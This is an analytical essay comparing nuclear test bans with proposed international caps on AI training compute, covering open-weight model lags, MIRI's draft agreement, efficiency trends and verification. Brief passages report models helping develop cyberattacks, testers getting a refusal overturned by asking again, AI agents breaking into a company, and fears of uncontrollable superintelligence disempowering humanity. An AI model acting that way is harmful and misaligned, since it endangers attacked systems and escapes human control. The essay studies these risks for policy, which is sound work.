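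Suspicion of a small test is also harder to get rid of than anger about a large one. The United States has not shown publicly that China carried out a nuclear test in June 2020, and China cannot prove that it didn't, so each government can go on believing what suits it. Under a policy of testing on an equal basis, an American president could order a test to match those that other countries are suspected of, even if they are not testing. China or Russia could then use the American test to justify one of its own.

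Still, suspicion has not ended the restraint so far. American officials and commissions have accused Russia of secret tests since at least 2009, and the United States has kept its moratorium. Losey reported a warning that full American tests would help rivals catch up, and that warning holds even if China did test in 2020.

The zero-yield rule is more vulnerable than the halt to larger tests. A government that thinks its rivals are conducting tiny explosions might secretly start its own while publicly observing the moratorium, as Eisenhower did in 1960. The ban would then become a low limit that nobody had negotiated. It would still block most of the tests a new thermonuclear weapon requires, but each government would decide for itself how much yield was acceptable, and rivals who detected an occasional signal would have no agreed limit to compare it with.

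The 1988 experiments suggest that instruments at Lop Nur, in Nevada and at Russia's test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya could detect explosions of about 5 tons, half the size of the one the United States alleges. Governments could install them without waiting for all 44 ratifications. The instruments would make future accusations about explosions of the alleged size much easier to check, but they could not confirm that a site had conducted no explosions at all, and they would not settle the argument about 2020.

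## Arguments for and against capping AI above the level of public models

Like a nuclear test ban, a limit on AI capability would have to start from what people already have, because some developers publish their models. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds, and a developer sets them by training the model on large amounts of data. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet.

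The floor in AI is what open-weight models can do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains why a government cannot easily lower it. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can remove the safeguards and share copies.

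### How far public models trail closed ones

Evaluators usually state the gap in months, comparing an open-weight model's release date with those of the closed models it matches. The table gives estimates from UK AISI, Epoch AI (a research group that tracks AI progress) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). "Cyber" means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems.

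| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
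| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, made all the models named here. For GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) named the closed models it resembled, and the lags in the table are the differences between release dates. The October figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

CAISI borrows its method from the scoring of school examinations. It treats models as students and test tasks as questions. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the model's capability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

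p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the ability (θ) of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800, and GPT-5.5, a closed model released by OpenAI in April 2026, scored about 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. A lag of eight months can therefore mean a large difference in ability.

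The estimated lag depends on the tests used. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. It scored 90 percent on a public set of science questions, compared with 96 for GPT-5.5, but only 44 percent against 78 on a software test that CAISI keeps private. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train on its questions, so the shorter estimates may understate how far behind open-weight models are.

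It is unclear whether the gap is closing. UK AISI's estimate of the cyber lag for 2026 is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. But it warned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026, and Epoch AI's October estimate is no shorter than those from July. Either way, the level of public models will keep rising as long as developers train and publish better ones.

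### The draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (first published in November 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which might have to keep the restrictions in place for decades.

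The agreement would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. It has four rules:

1. No one may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations.
2. Anyone who wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report the plan beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
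3. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval.
4. No one may use more than 10^23 FLOP for further training of a model that existed before the agreement.

The drafters chose these numbers to fit a separate rule on hardware. Owners would have to keep any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10^24, so a developer with unmonitored chips could not easily train a banned model.

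The drafters would have preferred to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The agreement would instead cap training compute, which developers can estimate in advance and inspectors can check because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* stresses that nobody knows how much compute it would take to reach dangerous capabilities, so MIRI set the cap low. A low cap also leaves some margin for improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which raise the capability that a given amount of compute produces. The agreement would also restrict research to slow those improvements.

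The draft cites nuclear test bans as precedents. Its commentary on the training limits relies mainly on the 150-kiloton limit of 1974 and mentions the 1963 treaty in a footnote. It says the 1974 limit hindered larger warheads "at least somewhat", which is about right, since the United States later fielded the B-83 bomb, whose yield is far above the limit.

MIRI has revised its proposed agreement but kept the compute limits. An earlier version, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave more power to a central international agency. If the agency did not answer within 30 days, a developer could go ahead with a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The November 2025 version gave the decision to the American and Chinese inspectors and added the list of approved techniques. The version published at a 2026 conference has the same two limits, and MIRI's *Summary* (May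 2026) condenses the same agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), a comparison of eight proposals, still lists all three of MIRI's thresholds.

### Caps above and below the floor

A compute cap can be set above or below the level of public models. Epoch AI estimates that several open-weight models took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They include DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. MIRI's cap is therefore a quarter or less of the compute used to train models that anyone can already download.

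Four of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would ban training above a set amount of compute. MIRI's is one of them, and the other three set higher limits, one at 10^25 FLOP and two at 10^27. A cap of 10^25 would allow these open-weight models but not GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and released in March 2023. A cap of 10^27 would have allowed every 2025 model with a public estimate of its training compute. The largest was Grok 4, at very roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

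A limit on training compute corresponds only loosely to a limit on capability. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a third of the compute used to train GPT-4, yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. A ban on large training runs could therefore forbid training a copy of GPT-4 while allowing a much stronger model.

If public models already exceed the cap, the agreement has to exempt them or try to withdraw them. Withdrawal looks impractical. Investigators for the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy, and that much of this use was hard to track. Their report compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which took years and billions of dollars to remove. Withdrawing models could be even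 harder, because they are not physical objects and someone who deletes one may have copied it first.

MIRI's proposed agreement exempts existing models. In its commentary, MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025 and accepted that governments could not stop people from using the ones already released. It thought governments could stop large modifications, which is the purpose of the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training. Companies could also keep offering their existing closed models. The agreement would therefore hold AI near the level of the best models that existed when it took effect, well above what anyone could legally train from scratch with the methods of that time. Each year of delay raises that level, because the exemption covers whatever developers have trained in the meantime.

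### Why stop above the floor

Supporters of a cap believe the gravest risks come from models much more capable than today's. Scher and colleagues accept that AI could cause mass unemployment, help people make biological weapons or make wars more likely, but think humanity would probably survive these. Their greatest fear is that developers will build superintelligence without knowing how to control it, and that it will permanently disempower or kill everyone. They cite experts who put the risk of extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, and they consider that risk unacceptable. MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

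If this is right, a cap could prevent the worst outcome while leaving every public model in use. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, or easy to control, has much less reason to accept the cap's drawbacks.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote his 2026 essay on restraint in a personal capacity, argues that safety research takes time, and that without enough time before each new generation of AI, developers may build something they cannot control. He expects AI to do much of this research eventually, but thinks the time available for it will still matter. He wants governments and companies to be able to stop if the evidence of danger gets stronger, which he calls "building the brakes".

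Carlsmith argues that a country can do better by holding back if its rival does too. This contradicts the common assumption that rival countries would never stop because each gains by racing whatever the other does. Suppose a country thinks the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The country has good reason to rush if its rival is going to, but if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. Counting extinction as worth nothing, rushing is then worth 0.5 times the value of a world the country leads, and waiting is worth 0.9 times the value of a world neither side dominates. The country should therefore wait if it values the second world at more than 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56 percent, of the first.

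On these numbers, each side would want to keep to a cap as long as it trusted the other to do the same. But the numbers are only illustrative, and the reasoning fails if one of the leaders does not believe in the danger. Carlsmith acknowledges that such a leader might race whatever the others did.

Stopping early may also make a cap easier to enforce. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, points out that training a dangerous model takes far more computing power than running one. Before such a model exists, governments need to monitor only large training runs. Afterwards, they would have to monitor how people use models, even on small groups of chips, which may be prohibitively difficult. The argument is strongest for openly released models, because a closed model stays on computers that governments can find, unless someone steals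 its weights.

### Misuse at the floor

A cap above the level of public models would not remove the dangers those models already pose. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. They did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop attacks, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused one of UK AISI's cyber tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

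UK AISI also tested whether models could attack a simulated company network on their own, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a closed Anthropic model released less than seven months earlier. Each attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result overstates what the model could do against a well-protected company.

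Specialists disagree about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. He wants developers to keep dangerous capabilities closed.

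Misuse of models that are already public shows that a cap is not enough by itself, but it is a weak reason to reject one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model, was still significantly weaker than the newest closed models. Without a cap, attackers will probably get models as strong as those within a year or so. A cap that took effect before then and covered open-weight developers could prevent this, and defenders could keep using the stronger closed models that already existed.

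### Lost benefits and rivals

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and that it would hurt industry and financial markets. Carlsmith adds that people alive today would have to wait longer for any benefits of safe superintelligence.

Public models may already provide much of AI's everyday benefit. One investor told Axios that open-weight models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' requests (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said that cheaper models were already good enough for many routine tasks. If they are right, ordinary users would lose fairly little from a cap at first. The main losses would be in the hardest work, such as scientific research, and in the profits that leading companies expect from models they have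 not yet built.

The leaders also worry that rivals would use a pause to catch up. Scher and colleagues contrast their plan with proposals to race ahead while slowing opponents, and cite a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In May 2026 Amodei said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. The House committee wants the United States to build a competitive alternative to Chinese open-weight models.

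If only the United States paused, Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The mathematical model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to expect it to take somewhat longer. The model assumes that a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and that it has less left to learn as the gap closes. That assumption fits the House committee's conclusion that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. Even so, the time a country gains by pausing alone is limited by the size of its lead.

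An agreement that bound both countries would largely answer this objection, but each would still worry about secret work by the other. In Gan's model, this worry grows during a pause because the world's stock of computing power keeps increasing. A cheater then needs less time to reach the level at which the leader stopped, and the others have less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both sides for 18.9 months. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but it is far shorter than the decades MIRI thinks a halt might need. To sustain a longer halt, governments would have to limit the growth of computing power or keep improving their monitoring.

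Carlsmith's own doubts are mostly about power. Countries that enforce a cap together may have to put AI development under the control of a few governments, and a badly designed agreement could give authoritarian governments an advantage. He also mentions an "overhang", in which progress accumulates while the cap is in place and then reaches an unprepared society all at once. MIRI concedes that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers, but thinks a private company that controlled superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. Carlsmith still supports preparing to stop, and thinks even a temporary halt could help. But he does not want safety researchers to give up technical work to campaign for one, and he accepts that a particular agreement could do more harm than good even if serious danger remained.

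By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any international limit on training compute or AI capability. The White House had set up a voluntary framework to review certain closed models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reported that the framework did not cover open-weight models.

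## Where the comparison between test bans and AI caps holds and fails

Nuclear test bans restrained warheads mainly because militaries distrusted untested designs and laboratories had no quick substitute for a test explosion. The advanced designs also stayed secret, few people lost money when testing stopped, and seismometers could detect most sizeable tests from abroad. A cap on training compute would face different conditions on nearly all of these points, though not all of the differences count against it.

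### Checking a weapon and making a model

A nuclear test checks a weapon that designers have already worked out. A government that skips the test can still build the bomb, as South Africa did, but it lacks evidence that the bomb will work. A training run produces the AI model itself, so a developer who skips it has ideas, data and code, but no model. In this respect a compute cap is stricter than a test ban, because a government cannot get round it by accepting less confidence that the product will work.

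A violation of an AI cap would do more damage than a violation of a test ban, however. American laboratories typically needed about six explosions to develop a new warhead, and each copy then had to be built in a factory. An AI developer needs one successful training run, after which it can test the model on thousands of tasks for a small fraction of the training cost and copy it like any other file. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI writes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of a few. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a government trained a dangerous model and later agreed to delete it, other governments might be unable to confirm that it had kept no copy.

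A test ban can recover from a violation more easily than a cap. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and signed the first test ban treaty two years later. Inspectors enforcing a cap would have to find a forbidden training run before it finished. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as a plausible length for a large run, which would leave inspectors little time to resolve disputes over access.

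Like nuclear tests, large training runs show developers whether a method works. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A developer limited to small runs would be somewhat like a weapon designer without tests, unsure which promising ideas would work in a larger system. How much this matters depends on how well developers can predict the results of large runs from small ones. They could test this by recording a prediction before each large run and publishing how it compared with the result, but they have commercial reasons to keep such comparisons private.

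### Substitutes for a large training run

Since 1996, simulation has helped the nuclear laboratories maintain and modify warheads, but no country has publicly shown a clearly new type. However, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) suggests that purpose-built AI might help nuclear-armed states design more sophisticated warheads. AI developers, by contrast, already have several quick ways to make a model more capable without a larger training run.

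Developers can let a model compute for longer when someone uses it, which is one way to improve its output, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Reasoning models do this by working through many intermediate steps before they answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that switching to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, although these models cost much more to run. A cap on training compute does not count this extra computation, which is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance falls fivefold to tenfold a year for leading models.

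Developers can also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In an early example, a small language model kept 97 percent of a larger model's ability with only 3 percent of its training compute. The reduction is smaller when the aim is broad ability, and Epoch AI guesses that it is then severalfold but probably less than tenfold. Distillation also works less well as the model being trained gets smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 80 percent on a mathematics competition test. After training on its answers, a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 73 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent.

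Distillation takes little computation and can work with about 4 billion tokens (pieces of words). Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. MIRI's draft agreement would allow more than a hundred times as much for further training of an existing model. But distillation mostly helps a developer catch up with an existing stronger model, and is much less useful for going beyond every existing model.

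Better training methods and data are probably the largest substitute for training compute, since they let a developer get more capability from the same amount. How long a fixed compute cap would keep limiting capability depends mostly on how fast they improve.

### How long a fixed cap would hold

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same capability. Call the yearly factor r. If the largest existing model took F operations to train and the cap is C, a run at the cap will match that model after:

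years = log(F ÷ C) ÷ log(r)

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times MIRI's cap of 10^24. Scher and colleagues use a threefold annual fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. At that rate, developers could match Grok 4 without exceeding the cap after about 5.7 years. Until then, the strongest models would be the ones the agreement exempts. Afterwards, developers could legally train models stronger than Grok 4, unless governments had lowered the cap or stopped training methods from improving.

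The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a higher one and shows how researchers arrive at such numbers. The researchers combined many benchmarks into one capability score, S, and assumed that it depends on training compute like this:

S = k log(F) + b

The logarithm is natural. The constant k is how much the score rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three families, each with its own fixed training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. Because the three families gave quite different values of k, the full range for this yearly reduction runs from none to fiftyfold.

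The same paper's central estimates suggest that capping compute at the level of the largest current runs would roughly halve the pace of progress if methods kept improving as before. Leading models gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods and data would have produced about 0.3 points of that with no increase in compute, though the estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5.

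Epoch AI's best guess has since been that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. This includes post-training, when developers refine a model. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. That rate is relevant to matching Grok 4, but it is less useful for judging how fast developers could move past every existing model.

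| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a 10^24 run matches a 5 × 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 8.4 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 3.5 to 9.0 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 5.7 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 3.5 (range 1.6 to never) |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) | 2.7 (range 1.6 to 9.0) |
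| MIRI | About 60-fold | 1.5 |

Under most of these central estimates, a fixed cap would hold for about one and a half to nine years, far less than the decades MIRI thinks a halt might need to last.

The data behind these estimates are thin. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 AI systems and found no training compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model from 2026. Some of those 19 may have used far more compute than Grok 4, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows training compute for leading models growing fivefold a year. If the largest run was ten times as large as Grok 4's, a run at the cap would need an extra 2.1 years to match it at the threefold rate, or one extra year at the tenfold rate. Governments would need the companies' private records to do this calculation properly.

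### Whether a cap would also slow better methods

The table is based on the assumption that methods would keep improving at their past rate under a cap. The best reason to doubt this comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and measured how much compute each one saved. Most cut the compute needed by less than half, whatever the size of the model. The main exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. They found it was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16.

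The researchers then extrapolated to the much larger runs of 2023 and could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. The transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data contributed about 1,300-fold, and both help more in larger runs. All the other innovations in the study contributed only 2.6-fold. Much of what looked like steady invention may therefore have come from using two good ideas at an ever larger scale, and a cap would stop that growth in scale.

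If only the other innovations continued under a cap, efficiency would rise by about 9 percent a year, and a training run at the cap would need more than 70 years to match Grok 4. That estimated pace is probably far too slow, because the calculation leaves out better data and reasoning methods and assumes that nobody invents an advance comparable to the transformer. Epoch AI also objects that the researchers extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, and thinks better data explain much of the recent progress.

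*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) suggests that a cap would be less effective. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. About half would still have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 1/25,000 of MIRI's cap and 1/250 of the level at which MIRI would require approval.

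But these amounts are growing about 2.5 times a year. If the trend continues to 2028, the typical innovation that needs large experiments will take about 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's cap would start to restrict those experiments. Barnett also counted only published experiments, so the true totals were higher.

The two studies are compatible, because Barnett measured what it takes to discover a method and Gundlach and colleagues measured what it takes to benefit from it. Under a cap, researchers could probably keep finding new methods but would miss the gains that appear only in very large runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that they could adapt by learning to extrapolate better from small experiments or by turning to approaches that need less compute. The best way to find out which rows of the table to believe would be to repeat the comparison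 between old and new methods in much larger runs, with improved data included.

AI systems could also do some of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models what happens if AI takes over a growing share of AI research while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI learns to do new kinds of research task fast enough and needs less and less computation for the tasks it can already do. Each condition requires a return on research effort above one. Estimates from past trends are 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and progress accelerates in 49 percent of simulations. The model leaves out shortages of training compute, so it cannot show whether a cap would prevent the acceleration. But if the exempted models are good at research, a cap might fail sooner than the table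 suggests.

For this reason, MIRI's draft would restrict research as well as compute. Like the laboratory work India wanted to ban in 1996, AI research would be hard to check, since many useful experiments need only a few chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It would become much less feasible if AI systems could do the same work.

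### Whether public models would stop improving

Advanced warhead designs mostly stayed secret, so a test ban could preserve a wide gap between the simplest bombs and the best ones. In AI, the leading developers are only months ahead of the others. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading company pulls ahead with an advance, then other developers work out what it did, copy it and close the gap.

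If this is right, stopping the leaders would also slow public models, after a delay. Epoch AI considers three ways for companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute to keep up: having better ideas, copying the leaders' ideas, and distilling the leaders' models. Once the leaders stopped, the followers would gradually run out of new ideas to copy and new models to distil. They would probably close most of the remaining gap and then have to rely on their own research, which they already do a good deal of. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

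The effect would also depend on which developers the cap constrained. MIRI's cap is low enough to constrain open-weight developers directly. A cap of 10^27 FLOP might formally apply to everyone but leave open-weight developers free to keep scaling up for years. A cap that applied only to the leading American companies would have the same weakness as the 1963 treaty, which did not bind France or China.

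Leading companies sometimes withhold their strongest models or offer them only to selected customers, which lets outsiders test whether open-weight models depend on the leaders. Epoch AI expects withholding to make distillation harder, so slower improvement in open-weight models during these periods would suggest that they do. If they kept improving at the same pace, governments would have to cap open-weight developers directly to stop public models from improving.

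The small gap also changes who would benefit from an agreement. A test ban tends to preserve the American lead, but under an AI cap, followers could keep learning from the exempted American models until they had nearly caught up. The United States would therefore have less reason to sign than it had in 1996, unless its leaders feared the technology more than they valued the lead.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the spread of AI makes the nuclear comparison more misleading than useful. Companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two, and many models one generation behind the best were free to download. Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what states do with AI, as the United States and China limited hacking in 2015 by promising not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. Their objection is strong against any attempt to withdraw released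 models but weaker against a cap on new ones, because they accept that few countries make the necessary chips and that governments can control who gets them.

### What each restraint gives up

Few people outside the weapons laboratories lost anything when nuclear testing ended, and the American laboratories received money for other work instead.

A cap on AI would give up benefits that many people want. Klyman and Piliero point out that nuclear technology has fairly clear lines between peaceful and military use, since a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to weapons grade. General AI models have no such line, because a model that helps chemists design medicines could also help someone make a nerve agent. Scher and colleagues would let developers keep improving specialised systems such as self-driving cars but would stop general models from advancing, including in medicine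 and science.

The sums are also larger for AI. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of one data centre, which Anthropic and Amazon use at New Carlisle, at about $35 billion. Even allowing for inflation, that is several times what the United States spent each year on stockpile stewardship in the late 1990s. Under a cap, the owners could still sell access to existing models, but the data centre would lose much of its value for research, and AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. A bargain similar to the American one of 1993 would have to satisfy companies, investors and customers in many countries, rather than three laboratory directors.

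The longer governments wait to impose a cap, the more society would probably have to give up. *The Closing Window* lists society's growing dependence on AI among the hard-to-reverse developments that would make later restraint harder. Nobody can measure the benefits of models that do not exist, but governments could compare what people achieve with the newest models and with models a year older. If the difference was small outside a few specialised fields, the public would lose much less from a cap than AI companies would.

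### Monitoring and secrets

A country can detect another's nuclear explosion from its shock waves without asking permission, but training runs do not produce a signal like this. Satellites can find a large data centre and its power supply but cannot show what the chips are calculating. To check a limit on compute, governments would need records from the owners, monitoring devices on the chips, or inspectors in the building.

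This kind of access might make an agreement harder to reach, as Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He imagines an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. It would give both sides warning without limiting what they could build.

To check a declared run, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. The answers would also show how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, which sites do national security work and how a leading company organises its research, so an inspected country would try to release less. That would leave the other side with more doubt, which opponents of the agreement at home would use to demand stronger proof. Stronger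 proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Better technology might not break this loop. AI tools that help inspectors find a forbidden run can also help them infer secrets from records that look harmless, including ones they stored years earlier. Daley compares the problem to the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections, in which each number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept.

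Closer monitoring has sometimes made agreement easier, as the joint American and Soviet measurements of 1988 did for the 1974 treaty. The two sides needed to know only how large an explosion was, and they could measure that without examining the weapon. Daley wants AI monitoring to have a similar property, which he calls filterability. Inspectors would learn whether a run complied and as little else as possible, and the inspected country could check what the inspectors had collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks of unneeded information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that a system could do so against a hostile government.

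A cap would require more of inspectors than Daley's imagined agreement, and their task would get harder each year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so does the size of the groups of chips that inspectors must find. The draft's limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and a single chip after two and a half. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the limit would reach one chip in about fourteen months. By contrast, test ban monitoring has become easier, because instruments have improved while an explosion of a given size in the same rock still produces the same seismic waves.

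*The Closing Window* adds that developers might split a forbidden training run among many small sites, and that governments may refuse to open military data centres. As a last resort, countries could switch off their chips and let rivals confirm it, but they would then lose the use of existing models too. Inspectors would have some advantages for now, because most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips.

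Daley thinks monitoring training compute is reasonable in the near term but not permanently, because better methods and longer computation when a model is used make it a weaker indicator of capability. He wants governments, companies and independent scientists to test monitoring systems together before anyone negotiates a treaty. An international group of seismologists took two decades to do this for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. On almost every estimate in the table, a 10^24 cap would lose its effect within that time. Short joint trials could at least show whether inspectors can measure a training run without learning the owner's secrets.

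Shaw and colleagues doubt that AI fits this tradition of arms control. Past treaties mostly limited things that states could define and monitor, while AI may matter most through its effects on other systems. They want restraint to start earlier, while developers can still decide whether and how to release a model. At a meeting in California in April 2026, their research centre brought together more than 100 experts from governments, universities and AI companies. The organisers later issued seven principles, including human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and plan a second meeting for April 2027. Companies could adopt such standards much faster than governments could negotiate a cap. But the standards would not bind a developer that refused to take part, and one release is enough to give everyone access to a more capable model.

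Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject agreements of this kind altogether. They begin by noting that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. Daley accepts part of this objection. Some nuclear agreements worked because both sides could live with rough equality, but a country that expects a lasting monopoly on advanced AI has little reason to accept monitoring. The objection is much weaker if the country that wins the race cannot control what it builds, because its lead would then not protect it.
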